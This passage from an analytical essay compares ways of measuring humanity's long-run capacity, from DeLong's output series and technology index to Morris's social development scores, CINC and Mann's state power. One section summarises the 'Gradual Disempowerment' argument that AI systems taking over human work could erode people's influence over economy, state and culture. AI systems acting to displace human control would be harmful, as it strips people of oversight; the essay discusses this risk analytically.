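| Year | Population (millions) | Margin of error for population | Output per person | World output (billions) | World output adjusted for new goods (billions) |
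|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 95% | $344 | $1.4 | $0.4 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 75% | $404 | $69 | $19 |
| 1500 | 425 | 25–50% | $512 | $218 | $59 |
| 1700 | 610 | 25% | $607 | $370 | $100 |
| 1800 | 900 | 10% | $722 | $650 | $175 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 5% | $1,263 | $2,052 | $1,103 |
| 2000 | 6,272 | 1% | $6,103 | $38,282 | $41,017 |

(HYDE gives no margin for 1500, so the table shows the range between its margins for 850 and 1700.)

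In this series, world output grew about 160-fold between 10,000 BC and 1500, almost entirely because there were about 106 times as many people. Output per person rose by only half. Between 1500 and 2000, output grew about 176-fold, as population grew 15-fold and output per person 12-fold. This second increase took 500 years instead of 11,500 and left far more output beyond what people needed to survive. If a person needed $340 a year to survive, which is roughly DeLong's figure for a population that was hardly growing, then output above survival needs grew about 500-fold between 1500 and 2000, nearly three times as much as output itself.

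The early figures are very uncertain. Output grew about 80-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1500 if the starting population was 95 percent higher than estimated, and about 3,000-fold if it was 95 percent lower. HYDE also gives a second margin of error, twice as wide as the first, which would include negative populations for AD 1.

Sources for early population mostly agree, but this is weak evidence that their estimates are right, because they copy from one another. Newberry found that many of them go back to a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who relied on work from decades earlier. McEvedy and Jones based their estimate for the period before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today, and joked that they had occasionally pulled figures out of the sky.

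Income per person is even less certain, since DeLong derived it from those same population figures. His estimate for 1300 is $331, lower than the one for 10,000 BC. This drop comes from a population series that had stopped growing, not from records of wages or harvests. *How Much Wealthier Are We Today than Our Counterparts of the Past* (DeLong, 2022) uses evidence from skeletons instead and reverses the direction of change. DeLong estimates that hunter-gatherers had about $1,200 a year in present-day dollars and farmers before 1500 about $900, with the lower figure for farmers based on their stunted skeletons. He called his population figures for the earliest dates "barely even" guesses. The growth rate of the ancient economy is still disputed.

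The most widely used alternative, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025), starts in AD 1. It takes the World Bank's figures from 1990 onwards and extends them backwards with growth rates from two of Maddison's datasets, so each early estimate depends on all the later growth rates. If the rate for 1870 to 2010 is too high by 0.2 percentage points a year, the GDP estimate for 1870 will be about a quarter too low.

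Even so, the world produced many times more in 2000 than in 1800, whichever series you use. The size of the increase depends largely on how you count goods that didn't exist in 1800.

### Goods that had no price

The English banker Nathan Rothschild was the richest private citizen in the world in the early 19th century, but he died in his fifties of an infected abscess, before antibiotics existed. DeLong points out in his lecture that a course of antibiotics would have been worth nearly Rothschild's entire fortune to him. Historical output figures use recent prices to value the goods people had, and don't account for goods that weren't yet available.

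In 1998 DeLong tried to correct for this. He estimated that about three-quarters of spending at the time went on types of goods that didn't exist in 1800, so people could choose from about four times as many types. In some economic models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of types of goods. He therefore multiplied growth since 1800 by four, which gives the last column of the table. With this adjustment, world output grew about 234-fold between 1800 and 2000, rather than 59-fold.

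Newberry prefers the unadjusted series, partly because the factor of four is arbitrary, as DeLong admits. He also doubts that the new goods made people's lives four times better. DeLong wrote that he would be very unhappy if he could spend his income only on things made before 1800. Newberry replies that someone who grew up around 1800 wouldn't miss the newer goods.

The second objection matters for well-being but hardly for capacity, since an antibiotic kills bacteria whether or not the patient takes it for granted. But the arbitrariness is a real problem. Four times as many types of goods in the shops doesn't mean four times as many ways to shape the future, because some new types, such as vaccines, add more capacity than others, such as video games.

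DeLong adds that the answer depends on what one wants wealth for. If the aim is power over nature, he thinks the rise in average income from about $1,300 to about $11,000 since 1870 greatly understates the change. Anyone with a phone can now learn about distant events better than the Norse god Odin, who needed two talking ravens to do it. If the aim is the pleasure of commanding other people, the same rise overstates the change, because the total supply of obedience can't grow as the supply of phones can.

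### A fund and the world economy

In MacAskill's example, a fund that earns 5 percent a year for 200 years grows 17,000-fold. If the world economy grows at 4 percent a year, it becomes about 2,550 times as large over the same period, so the fund's share of it rises about sevenfold.

The real world economy grew more slowly than that, at about 2.1 percent a year between 1800 and 2000 in DeLong's unadjusted series. A fund that earned 5 percent throughout would have multiplied its value relative to world output nearly 300 times. If it had started with 3 percent of one year's world output, it would have been worth almost nine years of world output by 2000. By comparison, private wealth in France peaked at about seven years of French output. Long before 2000, the fund would have run short of things to buy, and its own purchases would have driven down its returns.

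A small donor can therefore expect compounding to increase their share of the world's wealth, which it can't do for humanity as a whole. The rest of the donor's gain comes from real investment, which adds to what everyone can produce. If every saver in the world earned the same return and reinvested all of it, nobody's share would grow, and savers would have more only to the extent that the world had more factories, better seeds and new inventions.

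Even for the donor, the calculation assumes that people will keep honouring the claim for 200 years. Wars, taxes, dishonest trustees and changes in the law can end it. Hobbes's miser has the same problem, but the donor will also be dead and unable to defend the claim.

### What a rise in output can hide

Once somebody has worked out how to prevent smallpox, any number of people can use the method without using it up. Its price may fall to almost nothing, so output statistics can record very little for some of the most useful knowledge. DeLong derives an index of technology from population and output per person, so the index can't measure value that the output figures miss.

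Output also includes things that people use up at once. A banquet adds as much to output as a sea wall of the same price, although only the sea wall lasts. Counting only investment would help a little, but it would exclude much of what parents spend on raising children, which may affect the next century more than any machine does. It would also include factories that wear out in twenty years.

Total wealth or output doesn't show who decides how to use it, or for what purpose. Output can be the same whether a million households control it or one family does, and very little of it may go towards the far future. A measure of aggregate capacity doesn't need to reflect how little goes to the far future, because the definition includes what people could do but don't. But this matters a great deal for MacAskill's influentialness, which concerns the good that someone could do with an extra unit of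 resources. If almost nobody is trying to help distant generations, the best opportunities may still be open to someone who does try.

A harder problem is that output could in principle rise while people lose their ability to direct it. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen through ordinary improvements in AI, without any machine seizing power. People influence the economy, the state and culture partly through deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because their participation is needed. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. The paper argues that if AI systems take over most of that work, the economy, the state and culture will be under less pressure to serve human interests, and people's loss of influence in each area will make it harder to resist losses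 in the others.

An output figure would reveal little of this. Suppose output grows tenfold while the share that goes to wages falls from 60 percent to 6 percent. Total wages are unchanged. By the labour yardstick, humanity's command over labour has grown tenfold along with output, even though human labour matters less than before.

One reply is that people would still own the machines. Shareholders could live on the profits and decide what the machines make, as landowners have lived on rent for centuries. For the many people who own little, governments could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Retired people in rich democracies already live this way, and they have considerable political influence although few of them work.

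This reply is a strong argument against the idea that people need jobs to have power. But retired people vote in countries that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire themselves. And ownership, as Manduca defines it, is a claim that somebody has to enforce. If courts, police forces and armies no longer needed human staff or human taxes, owners would keep their claims only as long as those institutions continued to recognise them.

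Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies even if AI systems reliably do what their users want. Companies could have AI systems that faithfully pursue their profits, and governments could have systems that faithfully protect their hold on power, while competition pushes them all towards a result that no citizen would choose. Another reply to the argument is that such systems would also warn their users about this result and help them organise against it, but the advice would help only if people could still act on it together.

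## Measuring capacity by energy and technical capability

Output figures depend on prices, which are hard to compare across centuries and don't exist for goods that nobody had invented yet. Measuring energy use avoids that problem, because a joule was the same amount in 1600 as it is now. Everything people do takes some energy, and humanity's total energy use can rise or fall. Another approach is to estimate how much useful knowledge people have, since the same land and labour produce more when people know better ways to use them.

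### The Kardashev scale

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the best-known energy scale in 1964, as part of the search for radio signals from other civilizations. A Type I civilization uses about as much power as humanity did at the time, 4 × 10^12 watts. A Type II civilization uses the entire output of its star, about 4 × 10^26 watts, and a Type III civilization uses that of its galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 watts. Kardashev expected humanity to reach Type II in about 3,200 years, which would require energy use to grow by only 1 percent a year.

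Later writers usually reserve Type I for a civilization that can use all the energy available on its planet. The American astronomer Carl Sagan turned the types into a continuous scale:

*K* = (log₁₀ *W* − 6) / 10

where *W* is power in watts. Type I then begins at 10^16 watts, Type II at 10^26 and Type III at 10^36. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. The logarithm of that is 13.3, so *K* is 7.3 / 10, or about 0.73.

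Humanity would need 500 times as much power to raise *K* from 0.73 to 1, since doubling its power use adds only 0.03. Morris (2010) estimates in *Social Development* that people in south-west Asia captured about 5,000 kilocalories a day each in 10,000 BC, counting food, fuel and materials. If all 4 million people then alive did the same, humanity used about a billion watts, and *K* was 0.30. Power use has since risen roughly 20,000-fold, raising *K* to 0.73. The scale suits comparisons between planets and galaxies, but watts are more useful for comparing centuries.

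### Using energy and steering events

According to Morris, people weaken and eventually die on much less than 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, and become obese on much more than 3,000. But they can always use more energy for houses, clothes, tools and transport, so energy estimates can reveal gains that barely show in income estimates. In DeLong's series, average income was only 50% higher in 1500 than in 10,000 BC. Morris's figure for energy per person rises more than fivefold over the same period, to 27,000 kilocalories a day, although part of the difference between the two series arises because Morris follows the most developed region of each period, not the whole world.

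The early figures are rough. Good statistics go back only to the early 19th century in the West, and they generally omit much of the wood and other plant material that peasants used. Morris took his starting points from a 1971 diagram by the geoscientist Earl Cook, which had six data points and no sources, then adjusted them using evidence about crops, wages, household goods and pollution. Fossil fuels account for only about 7,000 of the 38,000 kilocalories he gives for Western Europe in 1800.

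Even a perfect energy figure would be an uncertain guide to what people can do. A family that insulates its house and halves its fuel use stays just as warm, but by this measure it has become less capable. The historian Pomeranz (2011), in *How Big Should Historians Think?*, accepts that the 43-fold gap in energy use per person between the United States and Bangladesh reflects a real difference in ability. He is less sure how to interpret Canadians using twice as much as the Japanese, or North Koreans almost twice as much as Filipinos. Climate, efficiency, heavy industry and diet all affect these figures. Beef stew and ice cream take far more energy to produce than stir-fried chicken and berries, but they are not necessarily a better meal.

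Pomeranz also distinguishes impact on the environment from control over it. Hunter-gatherers can transform a landscape by burning it, and a society can set off changes it cannot later stop. He says that "having a big wrecking ball does not constitute control," and thinks control has to last for some time to count.

Steering events can also take very little energy. An engineer who opens a dam's gates uses a tiny fraction of the energy that the water releases, and the energy total is the same whether or not the engineer knows what lies downstream.

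### DeLong's index of technology

In *The False Calm Before Steam*, DeLong tries to measure the stock of useful ideas about manipulating nature and organising production. His index is average income per person multiplied by the square root of the world's population. It still depends partly on prices because it requires estimates of real income.

Population enters because resources are limited. Suppose the population of an island quadruples and nobody learns anything new. Each person has a quarter as much land as before, so average income falls. If income stays the same instead, the islanders must have found ways to get more out of the land. A simple formula for income per person, *y*, is

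*y* = *A* × (*R* / *N*)^*a*

where *A* is the level of technology, *R* is the quantity of resources, *N* is the number of people, and *a* sets how strongly scarcity reduces income. If *R* never changes, *A* is proportional to *y* × *N*^*a*.

DeLong sets *a* at ½, guessing that resource scarcity is half as important as technology. If the population quadruples, income then halves unless technology improves. Technology has to double to keep income constant, and the index then doubles too.

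If *a* is 0, scarcity has no effect and the index is just income per person. If *a* is 1, extra workers add nothing to total output, and the index is total output. DeLong considers both extremes wrong, because resources are scarce but each additional person can also work and think. He wouldn't insist on the square root, though, and asks whether anyone has a better idea.

The table compares his values with Morris's estimates of energy capture per person in the West. Where the two use different years, the table gives both years, with Morris's first.

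| Year | Energy per person in the leading Western region (kilocalories a day) | DeLong's index for the world (1870 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8000 BC | 6,000 | 0.062 |
| 3000 BC | 12,000 | 0.081 |
| 1000 BC | 20,000 | 0.147 |
| AD 100 / 150 | 31,000 | 0.29 |
| 800 | 25,000 | 0.31 |
| 1500 | 27,000 | 0.46 |
| 1800 / 1770 | 38,000 | 0.71 |
| 1900 / 1870 | 92,000 | 1.0 |
| 2000 / 2024 | 230,000 | 27.1 |

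The index rose about 12-fold between 3000 BC and 1870, and 27-fold after 1870. Most of the earlier rise doesn't show up in average income because population grew along with technology. DeLong uses this to answer people who think little changed before 1800.

Energy per person was 13 percent lower in 1500 than at the height of the Roman Empire, but DeLong's index was almost 60 percent higher. The index covers the whole world and counts supporting more people as greater capability, whereas Morris's energy figures compare the average person in Roman Italy with the average person in Western Europe.

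DeLong calls his figures guesses, and they change between versions. In the values above, technology improved by about 41 percent in the century before 1870. Three months later, DeLong (2026) gave 80 percent for 1775 to 1875 in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*.

The assumption of fixed resources also distorts the index. When people settle an empty continent, they gain land, but the index counts the resulting population growth as better technology. Boats and warm clothes may explain part of that growth, but the extra land explains part of it too. The index is also just 0.003 for 73,000 BC, when DeLong puts the world's population at about 10,000. So few people were probably not short of land. If a disaster had killed most of their neighbours, the survivors could have known nearly everything their grandparents did, and the index would still have collapsed.

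### Changing the exponent

The population and income figures from DeLong's 1998 series show how much depends on the square root:

| Exponent on population | What the index measures | Rise from 10,000 BC to 1800 | Rise from 1800 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Income per person | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| ½ | DeLong's index of technology | 31-fold | 22-fold |
| 1 | Total output | about 470-fold | 59-fold |

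The last two centuries brought a much larger proportional rise than the previous 11,800 years if the exponent is 0, and a much smaller one if it is 1. The two rises are equal at an exponent of about 0.4, not far from DeLong's guess.

His comparison of the periods before and after 1870 depends on the exponent in the same way. It uses newer estimates, with 15 million people in 3000 BC. If there were about 1.3 billion people in 1870 and 8.1 billion in 2024, an exponent of 1 would change his 12-fold rise before 1870 to about 115-fold and his 27-fold rise since then to about 68-fold. Growth was much faster after 1870 whichever exponent you use, because the later rise took only about 150 years and the earlier one took almost 5,000.

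The choice of exponent affects the order of the dates less than the size of the rise. DeLong's 1998 estimate of average income was slightly lower for 1300 than for 10,000 BC, so 1300 ranks below 10,000 BC when the exponent is 0. But the population was so much larger in 1300 that an exponent of just 0.02 reverses the order.

Plagues could in principle help to estimate the exponent. If a third of the population died and nothing else changed, the survivors' average income should rise by 22 percent with an exponent of ½, by 50 percent with an exponent of 1, and not at all with an exponent of 0. In practice, plagues also disrupt trade and kill people with rare skills, so the extra land per survivor would be only one cause of the change in income.

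The index is an incomplete measure of aggregate capacity with any of these exponents. If population quadruples at constant income, DeLong's index doubles but total output quadruples, because more people are using the better methods. Total output is closer to what everyone could do together, and DeLong's index is an estimate of how much of that comes from knowledge.

The index covers only necessities and simple conveniences. In *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging*, DeLong lists three things he can't yet put a value on: luxuries, culture, and the technologies of domination that, since 3000 BC, have let elites take about a third of what farmers and craftsmen produced. All three affect who shapes the future and how. Writing, for example, lets administrators track taxes and lets philosophers influence future readers.

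DeLong also accepts that a given rise in productivity changed how societies worked more before 1500 than after. He suggests starting a new age each time the index grows by a factor of about 1.4 in the earlier period, and each time it doubles in the later one. Equal percentage rises in technology may therefore not produce equal changes in people's capacity to influence the future.

### How Morris's index works

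Morris built an index of what he calls social development, a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. He wanted to explain why the West came to dominate the world, so he scored the most developed region of the West and of the East at intervals from 14,000 BC to AD 2000. The leading Western region was in south-west Asia at the start and in the United States at the end. The index therefore provides little information about most of humanity, whose capacity at any given time may have been well below the leaders'.

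It has four components:

- Energy capture is the number of kilocalories per person per day.
- Organisation is the population of the largest city, on the assumption that a huge city takes a great deal of organising.
- War-making capacity combines the size of armies, their weapons and how well they fought. Morris doesn't calculate it directly from these figures. He judges how each period's forces compare with later ones.
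- Information technology combines literacy with people's means of storing and sending information.

The society with the highest value for a component in 2000 gets 250 points, and every other society gets points in proportion. Americans captured 230,000 kilocalories a day in 2000 and got 250 points. The Japanese captured 104,000, or 45 percent as much, and got 113 points. Western Europe in 1800 got 41 points.

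This method gives early societies almost no points for war-making or information. If the armed forces of 2000 were 500 times as powerful as Napoleon's, his army gets half a point. Doubling its strength might have decided who ruled Europe, but would add only another half-point. Energy capture has grown only about sixfold since 1800, so it earns dozens of points for that year. All four components have the same maximum score, but the one that has grown least since a given date has the most weight at that date.

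Pomeranz calculates that around 1770, when East and West each had about 43 points in total, neither had a full point for war-making or for information. He also calculates that the West's lead over the East in energy captured per person in 1800, about 6 percent, was worth just over 2 points. That is more than four times what the West gained from all its improvements in war-making between 3000 BC and 1800. It is also more than six times what the East gained in information technology between its first known writing, around 1300 BC, and 1900, by which time China had tens of millions of literate people, a large printing industry and the telegraph.

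### Criticisms and replies

According to Pomeranz, energy makes up 75 to 90 percent of the total score at most dates before the Industrial Revolution. He concludes that for nearly all of history, the index mostly measures how much fuel a society burned. *Developing Scales of Development* (Currie 2014), a review of Morris's later book on the index, makes the same criticism. Currie notes that Morris acknowledged the problem and tried taking logarithms of the scores before adding them, which reduced the influence of energy but left the pattern basically the same. Currie would have preferred a scoring method that avoided the problem from the start.

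The pattern that survives is mainly which region, East or West, was ahead, and several other tests support it. Currie finds much the same sequence from the largest cities alone. The West led early on, China led from about 600 to 1800, and the West led again by 1900 with London, although Tokyo was the largest city in 2000. Morris also tried raising one region's scores and lowering the other's, first by 10 percent each and then by 20 percent. Currie says the broadest patterns remained, especially with the smaller changes.

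Different ways of calculating an index can show the same society ahead but give different estimates of how much human capacity grew. Suppose an index combines energy, which rose sixfold between 1800 and 2000, with information, which rose 500-fold. Morris's method gives about 42 points for 1800 and 500 for 2000, a 12-fold rise. Averaging the logarithms of the same data gives a 55-fold rise.

Pomeranz thinks "power" would be a better name than "social development". An 18th-century Prussian army with gunpowder weapons would have destroyed a Roman legion, but Prussians weren't necessarily better off than Romans. Military strength doesn't guarantee success, as the United States found in Vietnam and both superpowers in Afghanistan. Morris's full definition includes extending a community's power at the expense of others, as well as feeding and housing its members. His index therefore mixes power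 over other people with power to do things, and a high score could come from either.

Some criticisms concern individual components of Morris's index. The size of the largest city barely changed between the first century AD and 1800, but the proportion of people living in cities rose, and Pomeranz sees no reason to prefer city size as the measure. Currie notes that the city used for the West in 1500 was Cairo, although Morris places the leading region in Western Europe by then. He also objects that Morris set some of China's military scores by comparing its armies with Western ones, which partly assumes the result that the index is meant to measure.

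Morris replies to critics who would prefer other components that most of the plausible ones rose and fell together for most of history, so any sensible combination should give a similar result. This supports his conclusions, but it conflicts with his own criterion that a good component should be independent of the others. If four components mostly move together, adding them up provides much less information than adding up four independent ones.

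He considered using energy alone, which gives a similar chart, but kept the other three components because they have diverged from energy since the Industrial Revolution. He estimates that during the 20th century, energy capture per person a little more than doubled, while the size of the largest city quadrupled, war-making capacity rose 50-fold and information technology 80-fold. This is a good reason not to rely on energy alone for recent history. It also supports Pomeranz's suggestion of using separate indices for shorter periods, because the four components behave so differently before and after industrialisation.

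Morris gave each component the same maximum score, following the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, who gave his components equal points in 1956 because he saw no obvious reason not to. Morris adds that even if one component deserved more weight at some date, there would be no grounds for using the same weights over 16,000 years. He is right, but setting equal maximum scores is still a choice of weights. It gives energy most of the weight in 1700 and much less in 2000, though no one has argued that energy became less important.

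### Six series and the Industrial Revolution

*How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, which the researcher Luke Muehlhauser wrote mostly as a personal project, charts six separate series from 1000 BC to AD 2000 instead of building one index. All six are nearly flat for most of that time and turn sharply upwards shortly after 1800 (counting a fall in extreme poverty as a rise). Muehlhauser concludes that no other change in recorded history comes close to the one that followed the Industrial Revolution.

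He chose the series to measure human well-being, which he takes to include people's power to live the kind of life they want. Only some of the series are evidence of humanity's capacity to influence the future.

| Series | What it mainly measures | Limits of the early data |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Welfare | A slowly rising line stands in for data before industrialisation |
| Percentage of people in extreme poverty | Welfare | Estimates start in 1820, with a smooth line before that |
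| Percentage of people living in a democracy | Welfare, and who gets to decide | Ratings start in 1800, with zero for every earlier year |
| GDP per person | Capacity and welfare | Rough estimates, mostly inferred from population growth |
| Energy capture per person | Capacity | Morris's leading regions only |
| War-making capacity | Capacity | Morris's leading regions only, and partly his judgement |

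Life expectancy may have varied by about 5 years before industrialisation and has risen by about 36 years since, which is an enormous gain in welfare. Longer lives may also add to capacity, because people have more time to use what they have learned, but life expectancy doesn't measure what people can change. Democracy shows how widely people share political decisions, and it could spread without changing the number of things humanity can decide.

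Muehlhauser's study of well-being uses war-making as a proxy for technology in general. He reasons that a society able to drop bombs on the other side of the world can also fly people and goods there, and one that can mass-produce chemical weapons can probably make fertiliser and penicillin too. Military records are also unusually good, since historians, rulers and armies have all taken trouble to keep them. War-making is an odd choice for a study of well-being, but it makes more sense as a measure of aggregate capacity, which includes the power to destroy.

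Three of the six series are smooth or flat before 1800 because Muehlhauser had to fill in missing data. He says true life expectancy figures would drop suddenly after disasters such as the Black Death, then recover quickly. His finding that no earlier event caused a lasting change on a similar scale is plausible, but these three series provide little evidence for it.

Muehlhauser's GDP figures match the version that DeLong adjusted for new kinds of goods, which makes the turn look steeper. In that version, income per person rose about 34-fold between 1800 and 2000, compared with 8-fold without the adjustment.

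### Double counting and weights

Several of the six curves that turn upwards together overlap, so they provide less evidence than six independent curves would. Extreme poverty falls when incomes rise, so it partly measures the same thing as GDP per person. Burning more coal in factories raises both energy capture and GDP, as Muehlhauser recognises when he calls them only partly independent. War-making capacity also overlaps with energy capture, since Morris describes war-making as one way of using energy.

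Overlap between the series does more harm when someone combines them into one index, because the index counts whatever they have in common several times. Suppose a global dictatorship raises output, energy use and war-making capacity by 20 percent each, and halves a measure of political freedom. An index that weights all four equally rises by 2.5 percent. If the first three instead share a single weight equal to that of political freedom, the index falls by 15 percent. The index can't settle whether humanity became more capable, because whether it rises or falls depends on how many times its author counted production.

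Multiplying components can exaggerate the result even more. DeLong mentions an argument for measuring riches by multiplying people's income by the variety of goods they consume and the length of their lives. By this measure, people today would be 16 × 10 × 4 = 640 times as rich as their preindustrial ancestors, instead of 16 times. But people live longer partly because they can afford better food and medicine, so including lifespan counts some of the gain in income twice. DeLong wonders what such a large number could mean, other than that the difference is very big.

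Overlapping measures are still useful. Researchers on Seshat, a database of past societies that Currie works on, deliberately collect variables that duplicate one another. If no record of a city's population survives for some century, a related variable can help them estimate it. They treat the duplicates as several estimates of one thing and don't add them together as separate achievements.

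## Measuring capacity by political power and control over people

Energy and output figures show roughly what people could do, but not who decides whether to do it. Political power and control over people are closer to measuring who decides, although writers often treat the two as the same. Political power is the ability to make decisions that bind a whole society, or to prevail over other states. Control over people depends on how many people obey and in how much of their lives. A central bank committee that raises interest rates changes what millions of households can afford, though it gives orders to hardly anyone. The abbot of a strict monastery decides when forty monks wake, eat and speak, but has no authority outside the monastery.

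One rough measure of control over people is the number of days they spend following orders. An emperor whose 50 million subjects each owe him ten days' labour a year directs 500 million days. A dictator who decides how 2 million people each spend 200 days a year directs 400 million. The emperor rules 25 times as many people as the dictator but directs only a quarter more days.

The total number of days people spend under orders can rise or fall for humanity as a whole, so it is a level measure. But a person who obeys orders for a day can't decide how to spend it. If the total doubled, that could mean people were building canals that nobody could dig alone, or only that they had less time of their own.

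### The Composite Index of National Capability

Political scientists have put more work into measuring power between states. Their most widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which starts in 1816. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), the manual for the index's data, defines power as "the ability of a nation to exercise and resist influence". CINC covers only the material resources that contribute to this ability.

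To calculate it for a given year, you divide each country's figure for each of six components by the world total for that component. A country's score is the unweighted average of its six shares. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary world with two countries.

| Component | North | South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total population (millions) | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Urban population (millions) | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
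| Iron and steel (million tons) | 3 | 7 | 0.30 |
| Energy use (million tons of coal) | 20 | 30 | 0.40 |
| Military personnel (thousands) | 300 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Military spending ($ billions) | 9 | 11 | 0.45 |
| **CINC score** | **0.50** | **0.50** | |

If both countries double their soldiers and their military spending, North still has 75 percent of the soldiers and 45 percent of the spending. Both scores stay at 0.50, although the world now has 800,000 soldiers instead of 400,000. If only North doubles its soldiers and spending, its score rises to about 0.55 and South's falls to 0.45, even though South's military hasn't changed.

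That fall makes sense if you want to know who would win a war, because South is in more danger. But all countries' scores add up to about one every year (missing data can shift the sum slightly), so CINC can't show whether humanity became more capable after 1816.

A typing error in an earlier version of the data shows how the scores depend on one another. Russia was listed as having about 15 million military personnel in 2000 instead of 1 million. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* reports that the correction cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. The correction must also have raised the score of every other country with an army, though nothing in those countries had changed.

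Adding up the raw figures, without turning them into shares, would measure the total level of each component. But the Correlates of War Project warns that each component has quirks that limit comparisons over time. Military spending is in current pounds up to 1913 and current dollars after that, so inflation alone makes it grow. The urban figures include cities of at least 100,000 people through 2001 but only those of at least 300,000 from 2002.

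CINC also leaves out political institutions, the legitimacy of governments and the competence of officials. The Correlates of War Project accepts that these matter, but says they affect how efficiently a country uses its resources. The army figures usually exclude colonial troops under a separate administration, such as Indian soldiers under British command, so they miss some of the people an empire could order into battle.

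### Beckley's alternative

In 2007, China scored 0.199 on CINC and the United States 0.142, largely because China had so many people and made so much steel. In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that such gross figures are misleading because a country needs much of what it has to feed, police and protect its own people. He wants to measure what is left over. As a simple approximation, he multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person, so a poor country with a large population scores much lower than its GDP would suggest.

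One of his cases is Britain and China in the 19th century. Angus Maddison estimated that in 1870 China's output was about $190 billion and Britain's about $100 billion, but output per person was $530 in China and $3,190 in Britain. Multiplying output by output per person puts Britain ahead by a factor of three, which fits its victory in the Second Opium War ten years earlier much better than output alone does. The same calculation for 1820 puts China ahead by a factor of two, though Britain won the First Opium War only about twenty years later.

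Beckley finds that his measure predicts the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than GDP or CINC. He also reran recent studies from leading journals using his measure instead of theirs, and it fitted the data better in most of them. This is good evidence that wealth per person matters in a conflict. The test is slightly unfair to CINC, though, because its designers said they were not trying to build the best predictor of success in war or diplomacy.

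Predicting winners also only requires the stronger side to score higher. If you multiplied both sides' scores by ten, every prediction would stay the same, so Beckley's results don't show whether his measure would track humanity's total.

Beckley's measure of power, GDP times GDP per person, can rise for everybody at once. For the whole world, it equals population times the square of income per person, which is the square of DeLong's index of technology. The two measures therefore rank any two dates in the same order, although between 1800 and 2000 DeLong's rises 22-fold and Beckley's almost 500-fold.

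Beckley's measure, GDP times GDP per person, can also fall when nobody has lost anything. Suppose a country of 10 million people who produce $10,000 each is joined by 10 million farmers who produce $500 each and support themselves. Its GDP rises by 5 percent, but Beckley's measure falls by 45 percent. That fall might make sense for military power, if the army now has twice as many people to protect. It makes little sense for humanity as a whole, since the farmers can do as much as they could before.

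The Relative National Power project calls CINC and GDP the two most popular measures of state power in quantitative research, and has produced its own indices. These measure power as a state's potential to achieve the outcomes it wants in international affairs. States often want conflicting outcomes, in which case one can succeed only if another fails.

### Taxes

Tax revenue as a share of output seems to measure a government's control over its own people more directly. In the 19th century, the governments of Britain, France and the United States took less than a tenth of what their people produced. Governments of rich countries now take about a third on average.

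But DeLong estimates that elites in farming societies took about as much. Much of it went to landlords, nobles and temples, and much less to any central treasury. So part of the long-run rise in taxation may show only that governments now collect what other elites used to collect.

Tax figures also miss contributions that aren't made in money. A village that spends every March repairing the emperor's road may hardly appear in the accounts. Conversely, tax figures overstate a government's control when the money goes to pensions, because the recipients decide how to spend it. A government may also choose to tax less than it could. A parliament that takes 20 percent in peacetime may be able to take 40 percent in a war, so the peacetime figure is only a minimum for what it could raise.

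Even a perfect figure would mainly describe how people divide output between the state and everyone else. If a government raises its share from 20 to 30 percent while output stays the same, officials can do more and households can do less.

### What rulers can order and what they can carry out

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two things people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. A Chinese emperor in theory owned all of China and could do as he liked with anyone in it, but he could have someone beheaded only if he could find them.

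| Type of state | Despotic power | Infrastructural power | Mann's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal | Low | Low | Medieval European states |
| Imperial | High | Low | Ancient Egypt, Persia, Rome |
| Bureaucratic | Low | High | Today's capitalist democracies |
| Authoritarian | High | High | Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, both before and after industrialisation. According to Mann, no state before about 1850 could tax people's incomes at source without their consent or that of their neighbours or kin. Despotic power has gone up and down without any trend. Some of the earliest Mesopotamian cities had little of it, and so did some Greek city-states and medieval republics.

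Despotic and infrastructural power can also conflict. Mann thinks Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural power for despotic power. Neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain, whose government depended much more on people's willingness to take part.

Infrastructural power seems the best of the political proxies, because every state can increase it at the same time. Mann traces its growth to techniques such as writing, coinage, standard weights, better roads and the telegraph, none of which belongs only to the state. Merchants, for example, can use the same roads as tax collectors. A rise in infrastructural power is therefore often a sign that a whole society has become better at organising itself, which is close to what Parsons meant by collective power.

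However, it is much easier to describe than to measure. Mann gives types and examples but no series of numbers. You could build one from literacy rates or the time a message takes to cross the country, but these would mostly measure technology again. Message times also wouldn't show whether local officials follow the instructions they receive.

Such a series also would not show what people use the power for. A register of addresses that helps a government pay pensions also lets the police look up where everybody lives. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), which looks at the United States, raises the possibility that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime. It also describes this power as reciprocal, with both the state and civil society gaining something from it.

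### The largest state's share of humanity

Historical atlases make another kind of measurement possible. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used their coloured patches to estimate how much of the world each large state had held over 5,000 years. He summarised the results as an "effective number" of states:

*N* = 1 / Σ *s*²

where *s* is each state's share of the world's land or people. Ten equal states give an *N* of 10. If one of them conquers four others, it has half of the total and the other five have a tenth each, so *N* is 1 / (0.25 + 0.05), or about 3.3.

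Over the 5,000 years, the effective number fell from close to a million to 24 by land area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population. The early figures depend heavily on Taagepera's assumption that the blank parts of the map belonged to small independent groups, perhaps no bigger than a family. The trend was fairly steady apart from three sudden increases in the size of states, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600.

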